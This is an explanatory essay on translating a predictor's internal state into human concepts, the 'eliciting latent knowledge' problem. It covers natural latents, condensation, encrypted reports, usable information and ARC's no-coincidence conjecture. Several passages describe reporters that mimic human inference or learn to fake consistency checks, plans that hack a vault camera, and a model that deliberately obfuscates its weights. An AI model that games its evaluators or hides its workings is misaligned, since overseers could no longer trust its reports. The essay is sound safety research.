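The approximate version also gives the right answer when the scratch comes back in one video out of a thousand. A predictor that has dropped the scratch leaves 0.001 bits of information shared between past and future. The past frames leave no uncertainty about which ball has the scratch, and the future frames leave 0.999 bits on average. These three amounts add up to one bit, which is all the initial uncertainty, so the bound is correct but does not rule out losing the scratch.

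Memory limits made the scratch easy to lose, but they can also help the translator. Every mediator determines a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will therefore often represent natural latents internally. The theorem also implies that an exact natural latent between past and future carries the same information as Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal state, so the smallest perfect predictor stores only the natural latent.

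### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The concept to translate is the median of the first batch.

The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent given the bias. The median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch gives it exactly but the second batch can give a different median if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. As a rough check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. About 6% of the possible biases are therefore too close to one half for the second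 batch to predict the first median reliably. Each of those leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

With a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that this bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. The tighter bound follows from counting the two redundancy errors separately, because the first batch leaves no error. A direct calculation gives an actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits, which is below both bounds.

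The guarantee also covers other models of the coin. Bob might have no notion of bias and use an opaque set of numbers instead. As long as those numbers screen off one batch from the other, they determine Carol's median to within the same 0.12 bits.

### What the converse gives to the other side

Alice's guarantee has to hold for any mediator that Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies the definition because X₁ can no longer vary once it is known, so it is trivially independent of X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Given that both latents mediate and the forecasts agree, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

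So the theorem supports both sides of the argument. Every model that mediates between the observations determines any human concept that is redundant across them, but if a concept isn't redundant, some equally good model exists from which nobody could recover it.

In Carol's coin example, whether heads outnumber tails is nearly redundant, but the exact bias isn't, because 1,000 flips can't distinguish a bias of 0.700 from one of 0.701. If Bob's latent is the first batch of flips, he makes the same forecasts as Carol but can't recover the exact bias. A statistician would consider the exact bias the right way to describe the coin, so a concept can be useful and precise and still fall outside the guarantee.

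The converse establishes that models like Bob's are possible, but not that training produces them. A model whose latent is the past frames is a recording, and it lacks only information that those frames don't contain. A model whose latent is the future frames would have to generate the whole future first and then work backwards, and nobody trains predictors that way. A narrower theorem about the models that training does produce might guarantee counterparts for more concepts, but it would need assumptions about training, and Wentworth and Lorell make none.

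There is also the matter of how often natural latents exist. An exact one requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and that the two parts are otherwise independent. Most pairs of observations don't meet this requirement, and approximate versions can be trivial. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, describes two latents that are always available. One is a copy of either part, which works well when the two parts are nearly identical. The other is a constant, which is perfectly redundant because there is nothing to work out, and which mediates well when the two parts are nearly independent. One of them always achieves an error no greater than

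min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)]

For two fair coins that match 99.9% of the time, a copy has an error of only 0.011 bits. For coins that match 90% of the time, the better of the two trivial latents has an error of 0.47 bits, which is poor. A constant translates into every possible model but can't be used to answer any question, so a low error alone isn't evidence that anyone has found a concept worth translating.

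An earlier version of the theory used a looser kind of redundancy. Each part had to supply nearly all the evidence about the latent that both parts supply together, even if that evidence didn't settle the latent's value, as with an exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell first thought they had proved that a good latent of the looser kind always implies a good one of the stricter kind, but the proof had a fatal flaw. A computer-checked proof in August 2026 established the result, with the stricter latent's total error at most 1,771 times the looser one's. Later proofs reduced the factor to 96. With that factor, a looser latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a stricter one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, but this guarantee is still nearly useless for a yes/no question. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is about 2.

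### Condensation

Natural latents deal with one shared variable at a time. A person's picture of the world has many concepts of different breadth, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is an attempt to say when two such pictures must match. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better, and the amount of thinking required doesn't count.

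If two answers rely on the same facts, it is better to put those facts in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't have to fetch them twice when a visitor asks both questions. Ordinary compression aims to make the whole library as short as possible, and often nobody can then look anything up without unpacking all of it. Condensation favors an arrangement in which each question needs only the relevant part.

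In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, which Eisenstat calls the given variables, and the notebooks are latent variables. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the conditional entropies of the notebooks fetched, each measured given the notebooks with broader tags. A clerk who needs the notebook on fluid mechanics has already fetched the one on differential equations, so the fluid mechanics notebook can rely on it. No arrangement can score lower than the joint entropy of the answers. An arrangement that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a perfect condensation.

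*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then either cat or dog if the topic is animals, or either hammer or saw if it is tools. The topic takes one bit and each word takes one more, for a total of four. The table lists how many bits a clerk fetches under three arrangements.

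| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. The third contains the right concept but gives it the wrong scope, so word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, and the clerk has to handle both copies when someone asks about words 1 and 2. The topic is also an exact natural latent here, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

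Eisenstat's objectivity theorem is about two people who condense the same data. For any scope, such as words 1 and 2, we can collect each person's notebooks with that scope or one that includes it. If both arrangements are perfect, either collection determines the other. Kirchner notes that the agreement is cumulative, so the two people may still divide the information differently among the notebooks in the collection. An approximate version covers arrangements that are close to perfect. The theorem assumes that both people start from the same given variables with the same probabilities. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes the hope as getting from agreement on a few objective things, such as instrument readings, to a large stock of shared abstract concepts.

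Condensation covers more of a person's picture of the world than a single natural latent does. It can include concepts that concern only some of the data, and details found in only one observation, such as whether word 2 is "cat" or "dog". It still involves redundancy, since in a perfect condensation any one of the answers that a notebook serves is enough to recover it.

For the question of a faithful translator, though, condensation has the disadvantage of requiring both sides to be well organised. The natural latents approach places a condition on the human concept and requires only that the predictor's latent mediates. Training a predictor to forecast doesn't reward it for organising its state so that each question needs only a small part of it. If the state isn't well organised, the objectivity theorem doesn't apply to it.

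Demski points out that the given variables may also have no good condensation. One example is a lamp with two randomly set switches that is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Any two of the three states determine the third, so all three together contain two bits, yet each pair is independent. If the lamp's state is stored in its own notebook, a question about everything requires reading three bits, one more than necessary. If it is instead worked out from the switches, a question about the lamp alone requires reading two bits, also one more than necessary. Such arrangements are not unusual, so it is difficult to say how much of ordinary life the theorem covers.

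Demski has other reservations. The theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. It also depends on visitors asking several questions at once, because with one question at a time it would be most efficient to compress each answer separately and share nothing. A version of the theory based on written strings rather than probabilities has another flaw, which *Condensation and Relevance* illustrates with a coin that lands heads 99.999% of the time. Writing down one flip still takes a whole 0 or 1, so a notebook on the coin's bias saves no space unless someone groups many flips together first.

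Two people's concepts can also fail to match one-to-one when the concepts have no clear size. To make out the overall shape of a tree, for example, someone needs to see a good part of it, which may include a particular branch. It is then hard to separate what belongs to the concept of the tree from what belongs to the concept of the branch. In cases like these, one person's concept might correspond to several of another's. That may be enough for a translator, which only needs to compute the human concept from something.

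Kirchner tried the measure on real language models. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, sparse autoencoders, a common method for extracting features from a network, scored better than two alternatives. The top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight words of the opening. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word whole. Kirchner attributes this to treating word positions as the given variables, since the fifth word of one random passage has little in common with the fifth word of another. Kirchner tested the measure as a way of ranking features, but didn't test whether two well-organised descriptions agree.

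Kirchner also found that a concept's scope depends on how one looks for it. A language model that reads from left to right can't use the topic to predict the first word, because nothing reveals the topic until that word appears. Someone who assigned the scope by checking which predictions the topic affects would therefore tag it for words 2 and 3 only, which is the wrong arrangement in the table. So a concept can play a different role in a model's predictions than it does in the data.

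### Chairs, diamonds and the choice of observations

Neither theorem establishes which concepts meet its conditions, and the question "is this the same chair as yesterday?" is a hard case. Let X₁ be yesterday's video and X₂ today's. The answer is a relation between the two days, so neither video alone contains it, and redundancy fails. Redundancy might hold if X₁ were footage of the room through the whole night and X₂ were a carpenter's examination of the chair's glue and wear, because either one alone might answer the question. So whether "same chair" meets the redundancy condition depends on which observations someone chooses and how they divide them.

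Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide the observations. They note that this choice matters even for 1,000 rolls of a die. The proven error bounds grow with the number of observations, so they are poor if each roll counts as a separate observation and much better if the rolls are treated as two batches of 500. They say that communicating agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world, and nobody has done this for "chair" or "diamond".

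Some concepts look like promising candidates for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever part of a system stays the same over a long period while the rest loses information about its earlier state. A diamond in a locked room roughly fits this description. It stays there for years while the dust and light around it change constantly, and camera frames from this morning and this evening both show whether it is there.

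However, this works because the frames show what is really there. The diamond's presence is redundant across the camera and a weighing scale as long as both respond to the diamond. A plan that swaps in a fake of the same weight or hacks the camera breaks that link in the situations the owner wants to ask about. If such plans are rare in the data, they barely raise the average redundancy error, so the guarantee provides little assurance about thefts.

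The argument also assumes that both agents make the same forecasts, and small departures from this assumption can matter more than expected. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) examines what can happen when the forecasts agree only approximately. Suppose one agent expects to see two independent random strings of a million bits. A second agent expects the same, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second string is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001.

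The first agent needs no latent to explain the strings, so a constant is a perfect natural latent for it. The second agent has a natural latent that equals the shared string if the two strings match and is blank otherwise, with errors of only about 0.01 bits. By the second agent's estimate, this latent carries about 1,000 bits on average, and the first agent's constant contains none of them. The translation therefore fails completely, even though both latents are natural and the two agents' forecasts are nearly the same. An owner and a predictor that agree about everything except the chance of an elaborate fraud would be in a similar position.

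In *The Plan*, a research update for 2025, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem of shared concepts and says his main focus has shifted to finding the next one.

### A function without a size limit

Where the theorem applies, it guarantees a function from the predictor's state to the human concept, but it does not limit that function's size. The proof suggests computing the function by having the predictor generate some future frames from its state S, then applying f₂, the function that reads the concept off those frames. If the concept is exactly redundant, every sample gives the same answer, so one is enough.

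This is close to what a human simulator does. If people can compute f₂, they could have watched the forecast video and reached the right answer themselves. If they can't, perhaps because the only trace of the theft is a pattern of pixels that nobody knows how to read, the function from S to the answer still exists, but this method doesn't produce it. There might be a much shorter computation from S to the answer that skips the video, because the predictor may have had to infer the theft to get those pixels right. The theorem doesn't show that this shorter computation exists or how to find it.

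## The view that the translator exists but cannot be found or run

If S determines the answer, a table listing the answer for each possible state would work as a translator. But for a state of just 1,000 bits, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So someone can accept that the state contains the diamond's location and still doubt that the owner will ever extract it.

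A faithful translator could exist and still be unusable for any of four reasons. It may be too long to write down. It may be short but take too long to run. It may be short and fast, but no feasible search would find it. Or someone may already have it among several candidates and be unable to tell that it is the right one. Solving one of these problems can leave others unsolved, since more storage does not fix a failed search and a better search does not help someone recognise the right translator.

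Separately, a human simulator may need less computation than the faithful translator, in which case training may favour it. Both reporters may also fit the labelled examples equally well.

### Layers between the two models

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons in low-level physics, and a person who asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor modeled rigid bodies, the translator would need a rule for which arrangements of them count as a person. If it modeled molecules, the translator would also need a rule for which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and so on down through atoms to fields. Each added layer makes the translator more complicated, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on its complexity.

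They present this as plausible, not proven. They also acknowledge that the example isn't very realistic and couldn't be extended forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other kinds of mismatch could also make translation long, and that it may already be long for existing networks.

An appendix to their report makes the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. In the appendix, this grid is the entire universe. The humans in it see only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they have worked out a list of objects from how these counts change. A "D" has size 5, moves diagonally, and comes out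 of "Active" regions on 2% of steps. An "E" has size 13, moves along rows or columns, and is much rarer.

The predictor's model consists of probabilities for complete histories of the grid and contains no objects. It forecasts by discarding every history that conflicts with the counts so far.

Each human object here corresponds to a precise pattern of live cells, so it is clear what the faithful translator should do. To answer "is there a D at this place at time 30?", it looks up D's pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have this pattern at that place and time. It has to store every object's full pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. The human description grows more slowly, because "moves diagonally at speed 1" is no longer for a large object than for a small one. If the objects are large enough, the translator is longer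 than the whole human model.

The translator is still short enough to write down, since a pattern that fills a box of 3,000 by 3,000 cells takes nine million bits, or about a megabyte. The example shows that a faithful translator can be longer than a human simulator, which matters for which one training will choose. Length alone would put the translator out of reach only if the patterns were enormously larger, and that is the case where the caveat about finite complexity applies.

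There may also be shorter ways to pick out a pattern. Christiano and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know what diamond is in terms of quarks could describe it as a rare, hard, sparkly configuration that occurs in the earth's mantle, then search for a classifier that fits. In the Game of Life, "the most common five-cell pattern that moves diagonally" might identify D without listing any cells. Such descriptions make the translator shorter but require a search. That search might find a human simulator that fits the same facts about diamonds, and Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that any description of this kind would exclude it.

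The predictor in the appendix is unrealistic. A single block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 possible starting positions, and no computer could consider them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses the same game to argue that limits on computation change what is worth learning. An observer with unlimited computation can simulate the cells, but a limited one does better to learn which kinds of objects emerge and how they behave. A predictor that learned this way might well have something close to D in its state, and then the translator would be short. But its objects need not be the ones that humans have named, especially when the humans see only counts.

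### The cost of running a translator

A predictor can have simple rules and still have an enormous number of nodes, as a model of atoms would. Its translator might then be short but have to read a huge number of nodes. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a Bayes net with 10¹³ nodes, where almost any question might require looking at many of them. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cells.

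But the predictor already had to compute those nodes. A translator that goes over the state once and does a little work at each node probably takes about as much computation as the forecast did, so anyone who can run the predictor can run the translator. A shortcut that makes the predictor practical also makes the translator practical. For example, nobody could carry out the full sum over histories of the grid, but the predictor produces its forecast by drawing one history at random from its distribution. The translator could draw 1,000 histories in the same way and count how many contain a D, which would usually give the probability to within 3 percentage points.

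Christiano and colleagues make this point in general terms when they say that a translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But a state can determine the answer to a question that the predictor never needed to work out, and then the translator has to do all the inference itself.

### An answer in cipher

Suppose a sensor in the vault tests the stone every hour and reports either "genuine" or "fake", with equal probability. It encrypts each report with a fixed 256-bit key and mixes in fresh random digits so that no two encrypted reports look alike. The encrypted report appears on a screen in front of the camera, disappears, and appears again later. To forecast its reappearance, the predictor has to keep the encrypted string in its state. Let Q be whether the latest report was "genuine".

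Because the key is fixed, each string decrypts to exactly one report, so H(Q|S) is zero. With the key, the translator is an ordinary decryption program that would fit on a few pages and run in a fraction of a second.

If the cipher has no weakness, someone without the key can only try possible keys. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

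More data wouldn't help. Suppose the owner has opened the vault 300 times and knows the right answer each time. A wrong key would get all 300 answers right with probability about 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the expected number of wrong keys that pass is 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁴, or less than one in ten trillion. The labels are almost certainly enough to identify the right key, but they don't show where to look for it. Gradient descent wouldn't find it either, because it follows small improvements and a good cipher has none to follow. A key with 255 correct bits produces output as random as that of an entirely wrong key.

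Avoiding one obstacle introduces another. A program that tries every key and checks it against the labels is easy to write, but it would never finish. A table of strings and answers would be fast, but nobody could store it. The only translator that is both short and fast contains the key, and nobody can find it.

The obvious reply is that this predictor never used the answer. Suppose a lamp outside the vault turns red an hour after every "fake" report, and the predictor gets the lamp's colour right. At some point, its computation must turn the encrypted string into something that determines the predicted colour. A reporter could read the result of that step without knowing the key. More generally, the reply is that a predictor has to compute with anything it relies on, and a reporter can read the computation at that point. In practice, training would probably never produce such a predictor,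 because gradient descent would have to find the key too. The trained predictor would instead get the lamp wrong half the time.

This reply is good and probably covers many of the questions people would ask about a vault, but it fails in several situations. One is the original example, where the predictor stores the string and does nothing else with it. By the informal criteria of Christiano and colleagues, this predictor doesn't "know" the answer, because no feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves the forecasts by doing so. Classifying the predictor this way doesn't help an owner who wants to know about the stone.

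The reply also fails if the answer will matter only later. Suppose someone will type the key into a terminal next week, and the screen will then show the report in plain words. A good predictor stores the encrypted string until then and could decrypt it once it receives the key, but no step of its computation today contains the answer.

A predictor might also use the answer only in combination with something else. If the lamp turns red only when the report is "fake" and the power is on, the predictor may compute this combination without computing "fake" separately. When the power is off, the combination is the same for a real stone and a fake one, so a reporter cannot use it to distinguish them.

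The most extreme failure would be a predictor whose whole computation is scrambled. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite any program so that nobody with feasible computing power can learn more from the rewritten code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were obfuscated this way, the usual methods of analysing a network's internals would be hopeless in the worst case. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble anything, so the worry is mainly about a model that hides its workings on purpose.

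Christiano and colleagues give a more ordinary reason the search might fail. Training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They see no reason to expect gradient descent and anything like human science to need the same effort to reach the same knowledge. They also want a method that adds only a little to the computing needed to train the predictor. By that standard, a translator that takes a thousand times as much computing to find is a failure, even if a long enough search would find it.

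### What a limited reader can use

Conditional entropy doesn't register any of this, because it assumes a reader who can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. First choose a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Q) be the lowest average error, in bits, that any reader in the family can achieve when predicting Q without seeing the state, and let H_V(Q|S) be the lowest it can achieve after seeing the state. (The error on each question is −log₂ of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.) The usable information is the difference:

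I_V(S → Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q|S)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If V is smaller, it can be much lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation with a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information about something but very little that a linear reader can use.

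For the encrypted report, let V be a list of fast programs drawn up before the sensor's makers randomly picked their key. Even if the list had 2¹⁰⁰ programs, each with a different key built in, the chance that one of them had the right key would be only 2⁻¹⁵⁶. Without the right key, no program on the list does better than a coin toss. So H_V(Q) is one bit, H_V(Q|S) is about one bit, and the usable information is about zero, even though H(Q|S) is zero.

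Decrypting the string raises the usable information to one bit. Ordinary information can't rise this way, because processing data never increases the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of their measure, since it fits how deep networks extract increasingly informative features from the same input.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of V. If V is the set of all short, fast programs, it includes the program with the right key, so the usable information is a full bit. The definition uses the best reader in V, no matter how hard it is to find. It can therefore reflect limits on a translator's length and speed, but it reflects the difficulty of the search only if V is limited to readers that a search could find.

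Finzi and colleagues study what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. They divide the information in the data into time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that observer, and "epiplexity", which is structure the observer can learn. They define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data, among models that run within a time limit. A rough way to estimate it is to train a network on the data, plot its error during training, and measure the area between the curve and its final level.

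A stream of encrypted reports would have almost no epiplexity for an observer without the key, because the error would stay flat and there would be no area to measure. Epiplexity captures the failed search better than usable information does. But it measures how much structure there is to learn, and Finzi and colleagues say that it is neutral on whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. The owner couldn't tell from a high score for the predictor's states whether any of the structure concerned the diamond.

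### Recognising the right translator

Suppose the search produces several candidates. The owner is then in the same position as people to whom aliens have given the source code of the universe. Christiano and colleagues guess that people might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules of the simulation unaided. Finding chairs and humans in the running program could take them much less time, perhaps years, because they could examine each step and compare it with the video. If the right correspondence did "click into place" once somebody found it, developers might be able to train a reporter to produce correspondences that pass the same test.

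But Christiano and colleagues have no procedure for checking that a correspondence is correct, not even an impractically slow one, and they say this effectively leaves them where they started.

Passing checks is the least reliable evidence that a translator is right when the translator is long. Very roughly, a translator with L bits of freedom can pass about L yes/no checks whether or not it is right. A 256-bit key that passes 300 checks is almost certainly correct, but a nine-million-bit dictionary that passes 1,000 checks may pass only because it has enough freedom to fit them. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about interpreting networks by looking inside them. If human concepts are a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that its evaluators are looking for. Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches in untrained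 language models, which suggests that this danger is real.

Checks that compare answers across many situations are harder to pass by accident. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault stops a robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera another 1% of the time. Some plans have a feature that looks innocent, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, but helps to corrupt the camera. Among these plans, the predictor predicts tampering 49% of the time, while people, who see nothing special in the feature, would expect it 1% of the time. The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases.

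A human simulator infers what could have caused the video of a safe diamond. It assigns equal probability to a real defence and a hacked camera, so it reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, it would report them together about 6% of the time. A faithful translator would report tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, with no correlation between them. The negative correlation is therefore a sign that a reporter is inferring causes from the video.

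But a reporter trained to pass this check could learn to fake the correlations. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They think choosing between several consistent stories also requires a preference for simple ones.

They were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A faithful translator's answers fit together because it exposes structure already in the predictor, whereas a human simulator searches for a story that makes its answers fit. Tracing the reason, if it could be done, might identify the right reporter even when both pass every check. They admitted that they had no good definition of a "reason".

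### Whether every regularity has a reason

This approach also assumes that there is a reason to find. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to turn that assumption into a precise conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

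The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit should send each of them to such an output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

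(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, but for a visible reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. So whenever the coincidence happens, some structure explains it and can be described briefly. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC believes is false. With 99%, the checker's task is easier because it only has to detect that a circuit differs from a typical random one in a way that might produce the property.

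ARC cares about this because a trained network is also a kind of coincidence. It forecasts far better than a network with random weights, and ARC would like to explain why from its structure. But even if the conjecture is true, it would be of limited help with translation, because it would guarantee only that a hint exists and that a program can check it, not that anyone can find it. The 256-bit key is such a hint. It is short and easy to check, but practically impossible to find. ARC also says that it isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the important structures will be understandable. Even a complete explanation of the predictor's success might therefore not mention diamonds.

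There is little evidence for the conjecture. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but acknowledge that large ones might not. They also say many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One critic in that discussion cites Gödel's work on the limits of proof: in any fixed system of reasoning, some truths have only absurdly long proofs. The critic expects the same problem in a system of looser arguments. ARC replies that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and that the checker isn't tied to any proof system. The critic also argues that much of mathematics is arbitrary, with no explanation shorter than running the computation. ARC accepts this for facts that aren't very surprising. For example, ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if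 each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no reason. The conjecture covers only coincidences too unlikely to be luck even after allowing for how many there were to choose from. These replies clarify the conjecture but give little support for it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is also sceptical in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). He describes a version for neural networks, in which the coincidence is that a network gives at least one positive output for every possible input. He suspects that when a network has this property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". With John Dunbar, he worked out when the question makes sense for very wide networks. Their paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), finds that random networks of this kind behave like random functions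 only if the nonlinear function applied by each neuron averages zero over normally distributed inputs. In the paper, they take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This gives sceptics more ways to challenge the conjecture, because disproving any stronger version would show that either the original or the extra assumption is false.

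The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still holds to the general principle, but its more recent update admits that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it. The update says that continued failure would be a huge red flag. To get around obfuscation, ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms, rather than rely on the finished weights. In the cipher example, this would be like watching the sensor's makers choose the key.

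## The view that some questions have no answer to translate

Some questions have no right answer, unlike the encrypted report, which had one that nobody could reach without the key. Every measure so far, including H(Q|S), assumes that Q has a value in each situation, but an ordinary question may not have one in every situation. Where it has none, even a reporter with the complete state and unlimited computation would have nothing to report, because of a problem with the question rather than the predictor.

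Sometimes the question needs only one more detail. Sometimes it rests on a mistake, and people have to ask something else instead.

### Repairing the question

Two lamps stand 300 metres apart and flash at the same moment, as measured by someone standing between them. A traveller passes at 0.6 of the speed of light, along the line between the lamps. If Δt and Δx are the gaps in time and distance for the person standing still, special relativity gives the traveller's gap in time as

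Δt′ = (Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

With Δt = 0, v = 0.6c and Δx = 300 metres, the flashes are 0.75 microseconds apart for the traveller, and the lamp ahead flashes first. Someone going the other way at the same speed finds the same gap in the opposite order, and nobody is mistaken. The question "Were the flashes simultaneous?" leaves out the frame of reference and has an answer once someone specifies one. People never noticed the omission because at 30 metres per second, the speed of a fast car, the gap is a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

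A predictor could store the geometry of the two flashes without favouring any frame. Its state would contain everything needed, and the reporter would only have to find out whose frame the owner meant. A better question is whether either flash could have set off the other. Neither could, because light takes a microsecond to cross 300 metres, and observers in every frame agree about that. An owner who asks whether the alarm and the door went "at the same time" may well want to know about causes.

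Specifying a frame, or anything else, does not make a question about phlogiston answerable. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off this substance, and that a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can hold no more of it. A predictor that models oxygen contains nothing that "how much phlogiston did the candle give off?" could refer to. But a translator could treat "the air is full of phlogiston" as "the oxygen has run low", and it would correctly tell a phlogiston chemist when the candle was about to go out. This rule fails when the chemist weighs burned metals, because metals get heavier when they burn, so the phlogiston they supposedly lose would need a negative weight.

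The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1970s that this vocabulary failed only some of the time. Joseph Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" for what he took to be air without its phlogiston. Sometimes he meant whatever fits that description, and nothing does. But when he breathed the gas he had made and wrote that his chest felt light, he was talking about oxygen, and what he wrote was true. If Kitcher is right, no single dictionary entry for the phrase is always correct. The translator needs to know what the speaker had in mind, which a model of the jar doesn't contain.

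Identical quantum particles pose a different problem. Suppose two helium nuclei collide head-on, like the two balls, and a detector catches one flying off at right angles. Did it come from the left or the right? Let f be the amplitude for each possibility, a number whose squared magnitude is the probability. If the nuclei were distinguishable, the probabilities would add to |f|² + |f|² = 2|f|². Because they are identical, the amplitudes add before squaring, which gives |f + f|² = 4|f|². James Chadwick confirmed this doubled rate for helium in 1930. On the standard reading, there is no further fact about which nucleus reached the detector, so a better camera couldn't answer the question, although it could have for the balls on parallel tracks.

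But a rival to the standard reading, Bohmian mechanics, gives every particle a definite path and makes the same predictions. In that theory the nucleus did come from one side, although no experiment can reveal which. Whether this question has an answer may depend on which of the two theories is true, and no observation could distinguish them.

Suppose a ship has 1,000 planks and its owner replaces one a week. After a week it is plainly the same ship. After 500 weeks people disagree, though nobody disputes the physics, and they disagree more if somebody has saved the old planks and is building a second ship out of them. A predictor might track every plank perfectly and still contain nothing that settles whether it is the same ship. People can make the question answerable by choosing a rule, such as "more than half the original planks", but an insurer and a museum might reasonably choose different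 rules. A few philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that there is an exact plank at which a vague word stops applying and that nobody can know which one it is. If they are right, the boundary depends on how people use the word "ship", and a predictor that models only the planks lacks the answer, just as the two-ball predictor lacks the scratch.

### Rabbits and rival theories

W. V. O. Quine doubted more generally whether translation has right answers. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but pointing can't rule out "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" (a brief stage in a rabbit's history), because both are present wherever a rabbit is. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the matter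 either. The linguist must first translate "the same as", and someone who prefers "rabbit stage" can translate that phrase as "a stage of the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not even one the linguist is unable to discover.

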